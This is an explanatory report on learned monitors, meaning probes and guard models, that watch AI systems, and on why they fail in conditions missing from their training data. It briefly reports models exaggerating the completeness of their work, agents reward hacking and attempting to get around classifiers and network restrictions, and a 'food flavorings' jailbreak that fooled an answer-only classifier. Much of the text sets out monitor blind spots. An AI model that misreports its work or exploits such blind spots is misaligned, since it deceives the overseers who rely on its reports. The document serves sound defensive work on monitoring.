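# Reliability of learned monitors trained on data covering few operating regimes

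## Learned monitors and operating regimes

A learned monitor is a classifier, trained on labelled examples, that watches an AI system and raises an alarm when the system's inputs, internal states or outputs look unsafe or wrong. Developers of large language models use such monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking, and increasingly to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves. Researchers on automated driving have built related monitors for camera and control systems. The labelled examples usually come from a few conditions of use, while the system runs under many more, so a monitor that does well on its developers' test data can still fail once the system is deployed.

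In a hypothetical example, a company offers an assistant that can search the web, run code and send email. The assistant occasionally misreports a tool call, for example by saying that all twelve tests passed when the log shows three failures, or that it sent an email when it never called the email tool. The company wants to detect these false reports, but a simple rule cannot compare a sentence like "I checked the invoices and they match" with a log. The engineers therefore collect 4,000 chats, all short and in English, and deliberately break the tools in some of them until they have 400 false reports. They label every chat and train a monitor on them. Then they turn the monitor on for all customers, including those who write in Korean and those who leave the assistant working alone for six hours.

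This tool-report monitor is hypothetical, but real models have the fault it is meant to detect. In the September 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model often "exaggerates the completeness of its work" and fails to verify important claims. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a related fault, in which an agent earns credit for a task by cheating. Goodfire sells tools of this sort, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

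### From input to alarm

A learned monitor computes a single number, called the score, from some record of the system's work and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The company decides separately how to respond to an alarm. It can block the reply, send it to a person, or pass it to a slower and more accurate check. Monitors differ mainly in which records they use as input.

An activation probe takes in activations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's internal states hold, and only later turned them into safety monitors. The simplest kind is the linear probe:

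score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number added to the result. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. With x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.5. A real x has thousands of entries. Training adjusts w and b until the bad examples score high and the good ones low, usually by logistic regression, which also squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1. A language model produces a new list of activations for every token (a word or a piece of one), so the probe needs a rule for combining them. The basic version takes a plain average. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) writes out this version in full.

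Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway. On its Alignment Science Blog in 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, with almost no extra computation.

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify another model's conversations as safe or unsafe. It takes more compute to run than a probe, and its verdict depends heavily on which text it reads. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes an attack in which people had Claude refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made a dangerous answer look harmless to a classifier that read only answers. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads each answer together with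 the question. In tests with human attackers, the new classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but it increased compute by 50%.

Guard models are easy to confuse with ordinary language models that have been prompted to look for problems. The 2025 paper *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* names prompting and probing as the two common ways to monitor a model. A prompted model has not been specially trained on labelled examples of the fault it looks for, so gaps in a training set affect it less directly, but its users still need labelled examples to measure its accuracy.

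Monitors of perception and control systems take in sensor data, or the activations of the network that processes it. For a camera system, nobody can write down from first principles what counts as a correct reading of a street scene. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, observe that engineers therefore treat the labelled data as the specification. One monitor in their survey records which neurons activate on the training images, and rejects the network's decision whenever a new image produces a pattern outside that record. This monitor measures how unfamiliar an image is, regardless of its label, whereas a learned monitor for the same camera would train on images that people had marked as read correctly or misread. Timing and control are sometimes easier to monitor, because engineers can state the required behaviour in formal logic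 and check it directly. The tool-report monitor, like the camera system, has only labelled data as its specification, and its 4,000 labelled chats don't specify anything about a six-hour run.

### Ranking and catching

Suppose the tool-report monitor scores ten chats, five with false reports and five with accurate ones.

| Chats | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
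| Accurate reports | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

One common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The positives here are the false reports. The five false reports and five accurate ones form 25 pairs. The false reports at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all five accurate ones, those at 0.70 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than two. The false report therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that false reports tend to score lower than accurate ones.

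AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but an alarm needs one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when the threshold lets only a set share of good cases raise an alarm. If the company accepts alarms on one in five accurate chats (20%), it can set the threshold at 0.55 and catch four of the five false reports, a recall of 80%. If it accepts no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 0.80 and recall falls to 40%. A second monitor could also have an AUROC of 0.80 but rank one accurate chat at the top, the five false reports just below it and the other accurate chats last. With no false alarms allowed, its recall would be 0%.

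Busy services work at the strict end of this range, since a 1% false positive rate on a million harmless conversations means 10,000 false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that appends a short instruction to each conversation, after which the Claude model that has just replied assesses whether the exchange was harmful. At a 1% false positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages do not account for misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

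A monitor can rank cases very well and still work poorly as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor of AI agents that has an AUROC of 0.94 but can lower the agents' success rate when its warnings lead to intervention. The paper also says that whether a threshold carries over to new conditions needs to be checked separately.

### Who runs learned monitors

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put learned monitors on live traffic. Anthropic runs a probe over all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, to detect hacking-related use. A guard model checks whatever the probe flags, and the system uses both verdicts to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic had earlier tried a similar system, designed to prevent help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It refused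 0.05% of harmless queries, and the company estimated that it added roughly 1% to computation. The refusal rate is an average over all that traffic, so it could be much higher for a small part of it, such as one language or one type of task.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations to its defences against hacking misuse (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). With its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, it also began monitoring all external use that involves tools for misbehaviour by the model itself (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring as a stack with activation probes at the bottom, as "Layer 0". Above them, a language model reviews what the probes flag, and agents investigate further. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised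 Actions*, OpenAI sets the probes to miss as little as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The same report says that reinforcement-learning runs of OpenAI's most advanced models and staff use of its coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This monitoring combines trained probes with language-model reviewers.

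Kramár and colleagues report that Google runs probes to detect hacking misuse in public versions of Gemini. All these accounts come from the developers, who chose which figures to publish.

### Operating regimes and coverage

An operating regime is a set of conditions of use similar enough that examples from it can represent one another. For most purposes, two short English chats about a failed web search belong to the same regime, so engineers can learn something about one from a label on the other. Much of the difference between regimes for language models lies along six dimensions, and the tool-report monitor's training data covers a small part of each.

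| Dimension | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | English, Korean and eight others |
| Context length (how much text the model has before it) | up to 2,000 tokens | up to several hundred thousand |
| Number of turns | two to four | one to several hundred |
| Chat or agent use | chat | chat, and unattended work lasting hours |
| Tool access | search, code, email | the same, plus tools that customers connect |
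| Model version | the current one | the current one and its successors |

Some of these differences have already caused trouble or led developers to expect it. OpenAI warned users of Astra that its safeguards might stop legitimate work by mistake, including long-running agent tasks. The model version also matters, even when users change nothing. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it answers. A monitor trained on the predecessor's notes would therefore have less evidence to use. Probes have a similar problem because a new model computes new activations, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists the ageing of monitors after model updates as a separate research problem.

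Ten languages, three bands of context length, two bands of turn count, two types of use (chat or agent), three sets of tools and two model versions give 720 possible regimes. Many never occur, and some of the rest will turn out to be similar enough to merge. Suppose 60 distinct regimes remain and the training data contains one of them. Coverage, the share of regimes met in use that the training data contains, is then one in 60, or just under 2%. This measure doesn't account for how much traffic each regime gets. If the one covered regime is short English chats, and these make up half of all traffic, the monitor's average score on live traffic could look respectable. The worst false reports may still come from long runs that nobody is watching.

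Boundaries between regimes can only be found by testing. Whether Korean and English chats form one regime or two, for example, depends on the monitor and the fault it looks for, so the engineers have to label some Korean chats and compare the monitor's results in the two languages.

Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between a monitor's training data and the data it receives in use. The clearest example is an input from a regime missing from the training data. Shift also occurs when the proportions of regimes in the training data change in use. For example, if chats about code grow from a tenth of traffic to half, the monitor's overall error rate changes even though none of the chats are of a new kind.

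### Why labelled data covers few regimes

Failures are rare. While monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to reach a service illegitimately, at a rate below 0.01%. That rate includes only what the monitoring caught. If one record in 10,000 holds a failure, a team that wants 500 genuine examples has to go through five million records, and most of the examples will come from whichever regime carries the most traffic. If the team searches with its existing monitor, the failures that monitor misses will also be missing from the next training set. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity its probes clear to further review, which is one way to find some of these missed failures.

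Developers can also stage failures, as the invented company did when it broke its tools, but the staged examples cover only regimes that somebody thought of. To train its classifiers against hacking, Anthropic started with a set of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the attacks that worried it most, and added attacks from automated testers. It weighted the data towards long-running agent tasks because it believed these make widespread abuse possible. This is a sensible guess about where harm will occur, but the effort could have gone into covering other regimes.

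Labels cost more in some regimes than in others. A request to attack a computer system can closely resemble a request to defend one, so Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short prompts. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens also raised their training costs 22-fold. At the invented company, checking a short chat against one tool call takes a minute, while checking a six-hour run with 300 calls could take an afternoon, and the Korean chats need someone who reads Korean.

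Spending more money does not help with uses that have not appeared yet. Zhang and colleagues write that since June 2026 their method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, even though Anthropic already ran several layers of classifiers. The invented company lets customers connect their own tools, and its engineers cannot label a false report about a tool that nobody has built yet.

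## How a smoothness assumption extends a small dataset

The tool-report monitor was trained on 4,000 labelled chats, but the company needs a score for every chat it serves. The score for an unlabelled chat depends on those labels and on an assumption about which chats are similar. Most learned monitors rely on the smoothness assumption, which says that inputs close together, under some stated measure of distance, have the same or nearly the same label. One label can then cover a neighbourhood of inputs, and the larger the neighbourhood, the fewer labels the company has to pay for.

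### Why the data cannot settle an unseen case

Take three measurements: y = 1 at x = 1, y = 2 at x = 2 and y = 3 at x = 3. The line y = x fits them exactly. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added term is zero at all three points, whatever the value of c. At x = 4 the curve gives 4 + 6c, which can be any number at all. At x = 2.5 it gives 2.5 − 0.375c, which can also be any number. A fourth measurement would only add another bracket to the product. In the same way, a rule that labels all 4,000 chats correctly and calls every other chat a false report fits the company's data perfectly, and so does a rule that calls every other chat accurate.

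Even plausible rules can disagree just as badly. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine function with an approximation, its degree-nine Taylor polynomial. The two differ by less than 1.1% between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Noise in the labels makes the choice harder still. Suppose two candidates differ by ε (root mean square) over the training range, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n examples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, whatever procedure is used to choose between them, at least one candidate has a probability of at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ) of being chosen when it is true, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When n is 4,000 and ε is one hundredth of σ, the limit is Φ(0.32), or about 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The limit also applies to cross-validation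 and to tests on held-out data from the same range, so the company can't tell from a good test result on short English chats which candidate will hold up in six-hour runs.

Both candidates in this proof can be smooth, so assuming smoothness helps only near the labelled examples. Predictions far from those examples need a stronger assumption.

### Between the examples and beyond them

Interpolation means predicting between labelled examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define extrapolation more exactly as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, the region that training examples can come from. If the labelled chats run from 200 to 2,000 tokens, with plenty at every length, the monitor interpolates in length at 1,000 tokens and extrapolates at 300,000. Languages have no natural order,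 so Korean lies between two languages in the data only if the monitor's inputs happen to place it there.

Models with many features extrapolate more often than one might expect. Suppose a record has 1,000 independent features, and each has a 99.9% chance of falling inside the range seen in training. The chance that all of them do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so about 63% of records fall outside the range in at least one feature. Leaving the range in only one feature may be harmless. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, found that models in several social applications extrapolate for a substantial share of their inputs, and do so without warning.

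A monitor can also be unreliable on inputs inside the range of its training data. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports an experiment in which the only training inputs were 0 and 1. The models all predicted well at those two values, but each behaved differently between them. A monitor trained only on very short and very long chats could have the same trouble with medium ones. Distance to the nearest labelled example is a better guide to reliability than whether an input falls within the data's range, provided one knows how fast the right answer can change with distance.

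### How far one label reaches

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on that speed. It is the largest amount by which a function can change per unit of distance between inputs. Let f(x) be the true score of a chat x, positive for a false report and negative for an accurate one, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of f. For any two chats x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

Suppose the engineers have labelled x and know that f(x) = m, with m above zero. The true score at y can be lower than m by at most L times the distance, so

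f(y) ≥ m − L × distance(x, y)

The right-hand side is positive as long as the distance is less than m/L, so the sign can't change within that distance, and every chat there is also a false report. The same argument applies to an accurate report with the signs swapped.

If m = 0.8 and L = 2, the label determines whether a chat is a false report only when that chat is less than 0.8/2 = 0.4 away from the labelled one. A chat at distance 0.3 has a true score of at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, so it is certainly a false report. At distance 0.5 the lower limit is 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2, so the chat may or may not be one.

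L is hard to know. Labelled data can show that a proposed value is too small. If another labelled chat, 0.5 away from the first, has a true score of −0.6, then the score changes by 1.4 over a distance of 0.5, so L must be at least 2.8 and the first label reaches no further than 0.29. But no number of labelled pairs can show that a value is large enough, because two unlabelled chats may differ more sharply. The value of L is therefore an assumption, and the guarantee may fail if that value is too small.

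Yes-or-no labels cause another difficulty. They jump at the boundary between false and accurate reports, so no finite L holds for them. The guarantee requires a graded score underlying the label, such as how seriously the report misstates what happened, and the engineers need to know roughly how large that score is for each labelled chat.

The monitor's smoothness is also different from the smoothness of the true score, though the two are easy to confuse. For a linear probe, the Lipschitz constant under ordinary straight-line distance is the length of the weight vector w. The weights (0.5, 1, 2) have length √5.25, or about 2.3. This constant limits how fast the probe's score can change, but it doesn't limit how fast the true score changes. If the probe is wrong by e at a labelled chat, its own constant is K and the constant of the true score is L, then its error at distance d is at most e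 + (K + L)d. Making the monitor smoother lowers K but doesn't change L. With e = 0.1, K = 2.3, L = 2 and d = 0.1, the error is at most 0.53.

### What it costs to cover a space

Suppose each label covers all chats within a distance of 0.1, and d numbers between 0 and 1 describe each chat. The possible chats then fill a unit cube in d dimensions. If the distance between two chats is the largest difference in any one coordinate, each label covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these cubes fit along each axis, so the company needs 5^d labels to cover the whole space.

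| Dimensions (d) | Labels needed (5^d) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

If the engineers could place them perfectly, the company's 4,000 chats would be enough to cover five dimensions but not six. If the reach fell by half, to 0.05, covering ten dimensions would take 10^10 labels.

Assuming that the true function is smoother reduces the number of pieces needed to approximate it, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, d. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) consider a network that approximates a gently curving function with straight pieces. On a piece of width h, the error is at most about h² times the largest curvature, divided by eight. An error of ε therefore needs pieces of width around √ε along every axis, so the number of pieces grows as ε^(−d/2). This is half the exponent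 that applies when only a Lipschitz constant is known, where the number grows as ε^(−d).

Rocha and colleagues also measured how extra data affects a network of fixed size. They fitted x² with twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve bends in the output. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the bends better, which the network can do only where it has data.

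### Two ways to need fewer labels

Real monitors take thousands of activations as input, and nobody could collect 5^d labels for a d that large. One reason monitors still work may be that real data lies near a set of much lower dimension. If chats vary in only three important ways, covering them at a radius of 0.1 takes roughly 5³ = 125 labels, however many activations there are.

A small dataset may no longer be enough in a new regime. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the image networks it examined, activations for training inputs mostly lay in a few directions that the network's weights also used, while activations for unfamiliar inputs lay partly outside them. Similarly, three dimensions may describe short English chats well, but a six-hour run may also vary along a fourth that the labelled data didn't cover.

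The other option is to assume more about the true score than smoothness. If it is exactly linear in d dimensions, d + 1 well-chosen measurements without noise determine it everywhere. For ten dimensions, that is 11 measurements instead of almost ten million. Xu and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer neural network can also learn a linear function exactly from 2d suitably chosen examples, or 20 for ten dimensions. For examples drawn at random, their proof requires training data in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when they held one dimension constant in the training data or restricted some dimensions to one sign. The tool-report data has this kind of gap because every chat is in English.

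A linear probe still needs enough data for the number of activations. If each chat gives 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 unknowns, counting b, so even exact scores for 4,000 chats would leave at least 97 of them free. Their values then depend on the training procedure. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights puts no weight on a direction at right angles to all the training activations. If Korean chats differ from English ones only along such a direction, the difference doesn't affect the probe's score. This is correct if language is irrelevant to false reports, but not if the evidence of a false report in Korean lies along the same direction.

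### Caution and confidence far from the data

Two monitors can agree on every labelled chat and still behave in opposite ways far from all of them. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the scores at all inputs as random and correlated, usually with a correlation that falls as the distance grows. In a common version, the correlation at distance r is

k(r) = exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

where ℓ, the length scale, is set by the engineers or fitted to the data. Suppose that before any labels the model expects a score of 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. After one exact measurement of 1, the expected score at distance r is k(r), and the standard deviation is √(1 − k(r)²).

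For comparison, a linear probe can also score 1 at the labelled point, with its score rising by 1 for each length scale moved in the direction of its weights. Logistic regression turns that score into a probability.

| Distance from the labelled point, in length scales | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process: expected score | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian process: standard deviation | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
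| Linear probe: score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Linear probe: probability of a false report | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Three length scales from a labelled point, the Gaussian process predicts 1% of the labelled value, and its uncertainty has returned to its level before any data. The linear probe's confidence is highest where there is the least evidence. If the true relationship is linear, the probe is right and the Gaussian process loses a good prediction. Otherwise, the probe's 98% confidence has little basis.

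*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) presents probes of this kind for activations. With a single labelled picture of a rabbit, the probe gave a second rabbit a probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this to 0.60, because the network's activations for the two animals were close together. The method also shows whether a score near 50% comes from conflicting nearby labels or from a lack of nearby labels. The company would write a clearer labelling rule in the first case and label more chats in the second.

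Uncertainty measures based on distance can be too cautious. Rocha and colleagues tested several methods on an artificial rippling function and found that a model which had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based measures ranked those queries as the most uncertain. The test favours exact rules because the function has one, whereas nobody has written one down for false reports.

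### How neural networks extrapolate

Guard models and the more elaborate probes are neural networks, and their behaviour far from the data depends on how they are built and on the kind of unfamiliar input. The best-understood networks use ReLU, an activation function that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, the outermost of which extend for ever, and is linear within each one. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that when almost any input to a ReLU classifier is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it ends up in an outer region, where the gap between the class scores grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. Rescaling the confidences afterwards does not prevent this,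 and neither does rejecting inputs with low confidence. A classifier built from terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the data, as in the Gaussian process, returns to equal probabilities instead.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values and activations that the model has rescaled to a fixed size are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to a probe that takes either as input.

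Xu and colleagues found that the straight-line behaviour begins just outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs in that region, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time. So the networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root ones. The proof covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks, but the experiments showed the same pattern across depths, widths and learning rates.

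Kang and colleagues report that as inputs became less familiar, their networks' predictions tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that prediction is the share of each class in the training data. They saw the drift on eight datasets, with several architectures and three training objectives.

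The tool-report monitor's training data contains 400 false reports among 4,000 chats, so the constant is 10%. If the monitor behaves as Kang and colleagues describe, its scores in an unfamiliar regime will drift towards 10%, well below a threshold of 50%, and it will raise no alerts where nobody has checked it. Training on equal numbers of false and accurate reports would move the constant to 50%, but neither percentage reflects how often the assistant misreports in the new regime.

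The two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input, as a linear probe can show. With w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2, the activations (2, −1, 0.5) score 0.8. Tripling them gives 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, a more confident alarm. Xu and colleagues moved outwards along a direction in this way. The activations (2, 1, −1) are about as large as the original ones but at right angles to w. Their weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, leaving a score of b = −0.2. In the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, unfamiliar inputs matched the weights less well, the signal shrank from layer to layer, and the constants built into the network dominated the output.

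*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) offers a further reason why both can be true. According to its theory, a ReLU network with very many input dimensions gives nearly constant outputs until the inputs become very large. Training examples in such a space also tend to lie almost at right angles to one another, which makes the conditions for runaway growth unlikely.

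The drift towards a constant has known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images to fool a digit classifier, its predictions moved further from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence for text is thin. Only one of the eight datasets contained text (product reviews), and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift in the data more pronounced. Models' predictions are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could itself have made the drift look stronger.

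Tanh and sigmoid units flatten out for large inputs, and *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the outputs of networks using them approach a constant exponentially fast near the border of the training data. Rocha and colleagues measured a whole network of GELU units, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other.

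Ziomek and colleagues studied layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They prove that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its expected output within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. They also trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in the measured property, compared with 31% for the network without it. On familiar proteins, all the networks explained between 58% and 60%. Most language models contain similar normalisation steps, so a guard model's outputs are less likely to become extremely large, but its score can still be on the wrong side of the threshold.

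For fine-tuned language models, the labels on a few unusual training examples may matter a great deal. The 2024 paper *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* reports that a model's invented answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. The experiments tested factual answers, but if guard models behave the same way, one whose few strange training chats were all labeled "safe" would tend to pass strange chats in use. Developers can also deliberately set a default output for unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the classifier, whose score becomes the largest far from the training data.

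### Which inputs count as close

All of these results take a measure of distance as given, and what the smoothness assumption implies depends mostly on that measure. Suppose the assistant writes "All twelve tests passed" in two chats, but the log reads "12 passed, 0 failed" in one and "9 passed, 3 failed" in the other. Changing the first log into the second takes three single-character edits, which turn an accurate report into a false one. If the true scores are −1 and 1, then L is at least 2/3 per character, and a label with a score of 1 can determine the sign of other scores at most 1.5 characters away. Smoothness still holds under this distance, but it is useless for extending labels to other chats.

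Other measures give the same chats different neighbours.

| Two chats | Distance in text | Distance in activations | Distance in the state of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same claim, but the tests passed in one chat and three failed in the other | Tiny | Large only if the log has affected the activations | Large |
| "All twelve tests passed" and "The suite is green", both after twelve passes | Larger | Probably small | None |
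| The same false claim in English and in Korean | Very large | Has to be measured | None |

The company cares about the last column, because the label depends on what the tools did and what the assistant claimed. Activation distance is a compromise. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of unlabelled text may give inputs with similar meanings similar internal representations, so that some inputs from outside the labelled data fall inside it once they are converted to activations. This is the best argument for expecting a probe to carry over from English to Korean. It is unconfirmed for the model and layer the probe uses, but the engineers can check it with a few dozen translated chats.

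The distance between the same activations can be measured in several ways. Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, while Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the training data varies along it. Wang and colleagues use a measure based mainly on the angle between two lists of activations. Under this measure, two lists can count as close neighbours even if every activation in one is ten times larger than in the other, so even a Gaussian process can stay confident far from its training data in straight-line distance.

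A good choice of features can turn extrapolation into interpolation. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict sin(x) from x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π, where its average error was 155.9% of the function's typical size. When they gave an identical network the sine and cosine of x instead, the error in the new range fell to 0.3%, although both networks had done equally well in training. The sine and cosine of any x give a point on the same circle, and the training data already covered the whole circle. The same change of inputs cut the error of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, from 226.2% to 0.1% without retraining.

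The example is an easy case because the new inputs contain the answer. Using them also assumes that the pattern repeats. When Aguilar and colleagues scored the same predictions against the polynomial instead of the sine, the error was 99.8%. The training data had no noise, so the small gap between the two functions was enough to tell them apart in principle. Enough noise in the labels would hide that gap, and the engineers would have to choose the features on other grounds.

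For the tool-report monitor, the equivalent feature would be the number of claims in a report that the log contradicts. A six-hour Korean run and a short English chat would then be very close together as inputs if each had one contradicted claim. The company can compute this number for test results, where both the claim and the log contain a count, but not for claims like "I checked the invoices and they match".

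## When similar inputs do not behave alike

The company cannot count contradicted claims in most chats, so its monitor has to rely on the smoothness assumption, here that chats with similar activations behave alike. This assumption can fail even if the monitor gets nearly every held-out chat right, because held-out chats come from the same regime as the training data and share its peculiarities. It can fail for several unrelated reasons, and a check that reveals one will often miss the others.

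### A small detail decides the label

Suppose the assistant writes "I've sent the contract to the client" after calling the email tool. If the call contains "draft: false", the email goes out. If it contains "draft: true", the email stays in the drafts folder. Almost any general measure of distance puts two chats that differ only in this setting close together, but the assistant's statement is true in only one of them.

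The engineers can look for this fault with minimal pairs, which are pairs of chats that differ only in the detail that decides the label. They take 100 accurate chats, change the setting in each log and compare the monitor's scores for the two versions. A monitor that uses the setting should score the false version higher nearly every time. If it does so in only about 50 of the 100 pairs, it is no better than chance on this detail, however high its AUROC on ordinary chats. The edit should come near the end of a chat so that later messages don't contradict it. If the client answers the email two messages later, for example, the monitor's score may reflect the contradiction instead of the setting.

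The damage the fault does depends on how much real traffic lies as close to a change of label as minimal pairs do. Minimal pairs don't measure that, because they are constructed cases.

### How often neighbours disagree

Strictly, the smoothness assumption fails as soon as one pair of close neighbours has different labels. Probabilistic Lipschitzness is a weaker condition that allows exceptions but limits how common they are. For yes-or-no labels, it requires that for every distance r,

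P(a random chat has chats with the opposite label within distance r) ≤ φ(r)

where φ is a function that grows with r. Isolated freak cases with zero probability don't count. For graded scores, φ(r) limits the share of chats at which a Lipschitz constant of 1/r fails. Urner, Wulff and Ben-David (2013), in *PLAL*, describe the condition as a notion of clusterability, since φ stays small when the data forms clusters with one label each and little traffic between them.

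Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each chat, with chats spread evenly and the label changing at 0.5. Every chat within r of 0.5 has neighbours with the opposite label, so the share of such chats is φ(r) = 2r, or 10% at r = 0.05. If most chats lay near 0 or 1, the share would be far smaller, and copying the nearest example's label would rarely give the wrong label.

Engineers can estimate something close to φ from labelled chats. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) computes the share of each labelled point's neighbours that have a different label, then averages over all points. The neighbours can be those within a set radius or the nearest few. The result differs a little from φ, which counts a chat in full if any appreciable share of its neighbours has a different label.

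This disagreement rate should be compared with the rate for random pairs of chats. When 10% of reports are false, two chats picked at random have different labels 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. A rate of 15% among neighbours therefore means that a chat's neighbour predicts its label only slightly better than a randomly chosen chat does. Uncertain labels also raise the rate. If two neighbouring chats each have a 90% chance of being labelled "false", their labels still differ 18% of the time, even though the underlying chance is the same for both. The disagreement rate is therefore an upper limit on the average difference between neighbours in the chance of a false report.

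The same calculation works within a regime and across two. Suppose the engineers label 200 Korean chats and compare each chat with its ten nearest labelled neighbours in activations. These invented figures show a result that ought to worry them:

| Chats compared | Neighbours that disagree | Random pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| English with English | 4% | 18% |
| Korean with Korean | 5% | 18% |
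| Korean with English | 16% | 18% |

Within each language, similar chats behave alike, but the English labels carry almost no information about the Korean chats. No test within a single language would show this. Before concluding that the labels don't transfer, the engineers should compare pairs at similar distances, because even the nearest English chat to a Korean one may be far away. They should also look at false reports separately. Only about 20 of the 200 Korean chats would contain one, so the overall rate is a poor guide to these cases, which matter most.

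### The distance measures the wrong thing

A distance measure may leave out something that the label depends on. Anthropic's classifier that read only answers had this problem, which is why the "food flavorings" trick worked on it. A probe has the same problem if the monitored model's activations don't distinguish between two cases that have different labels.

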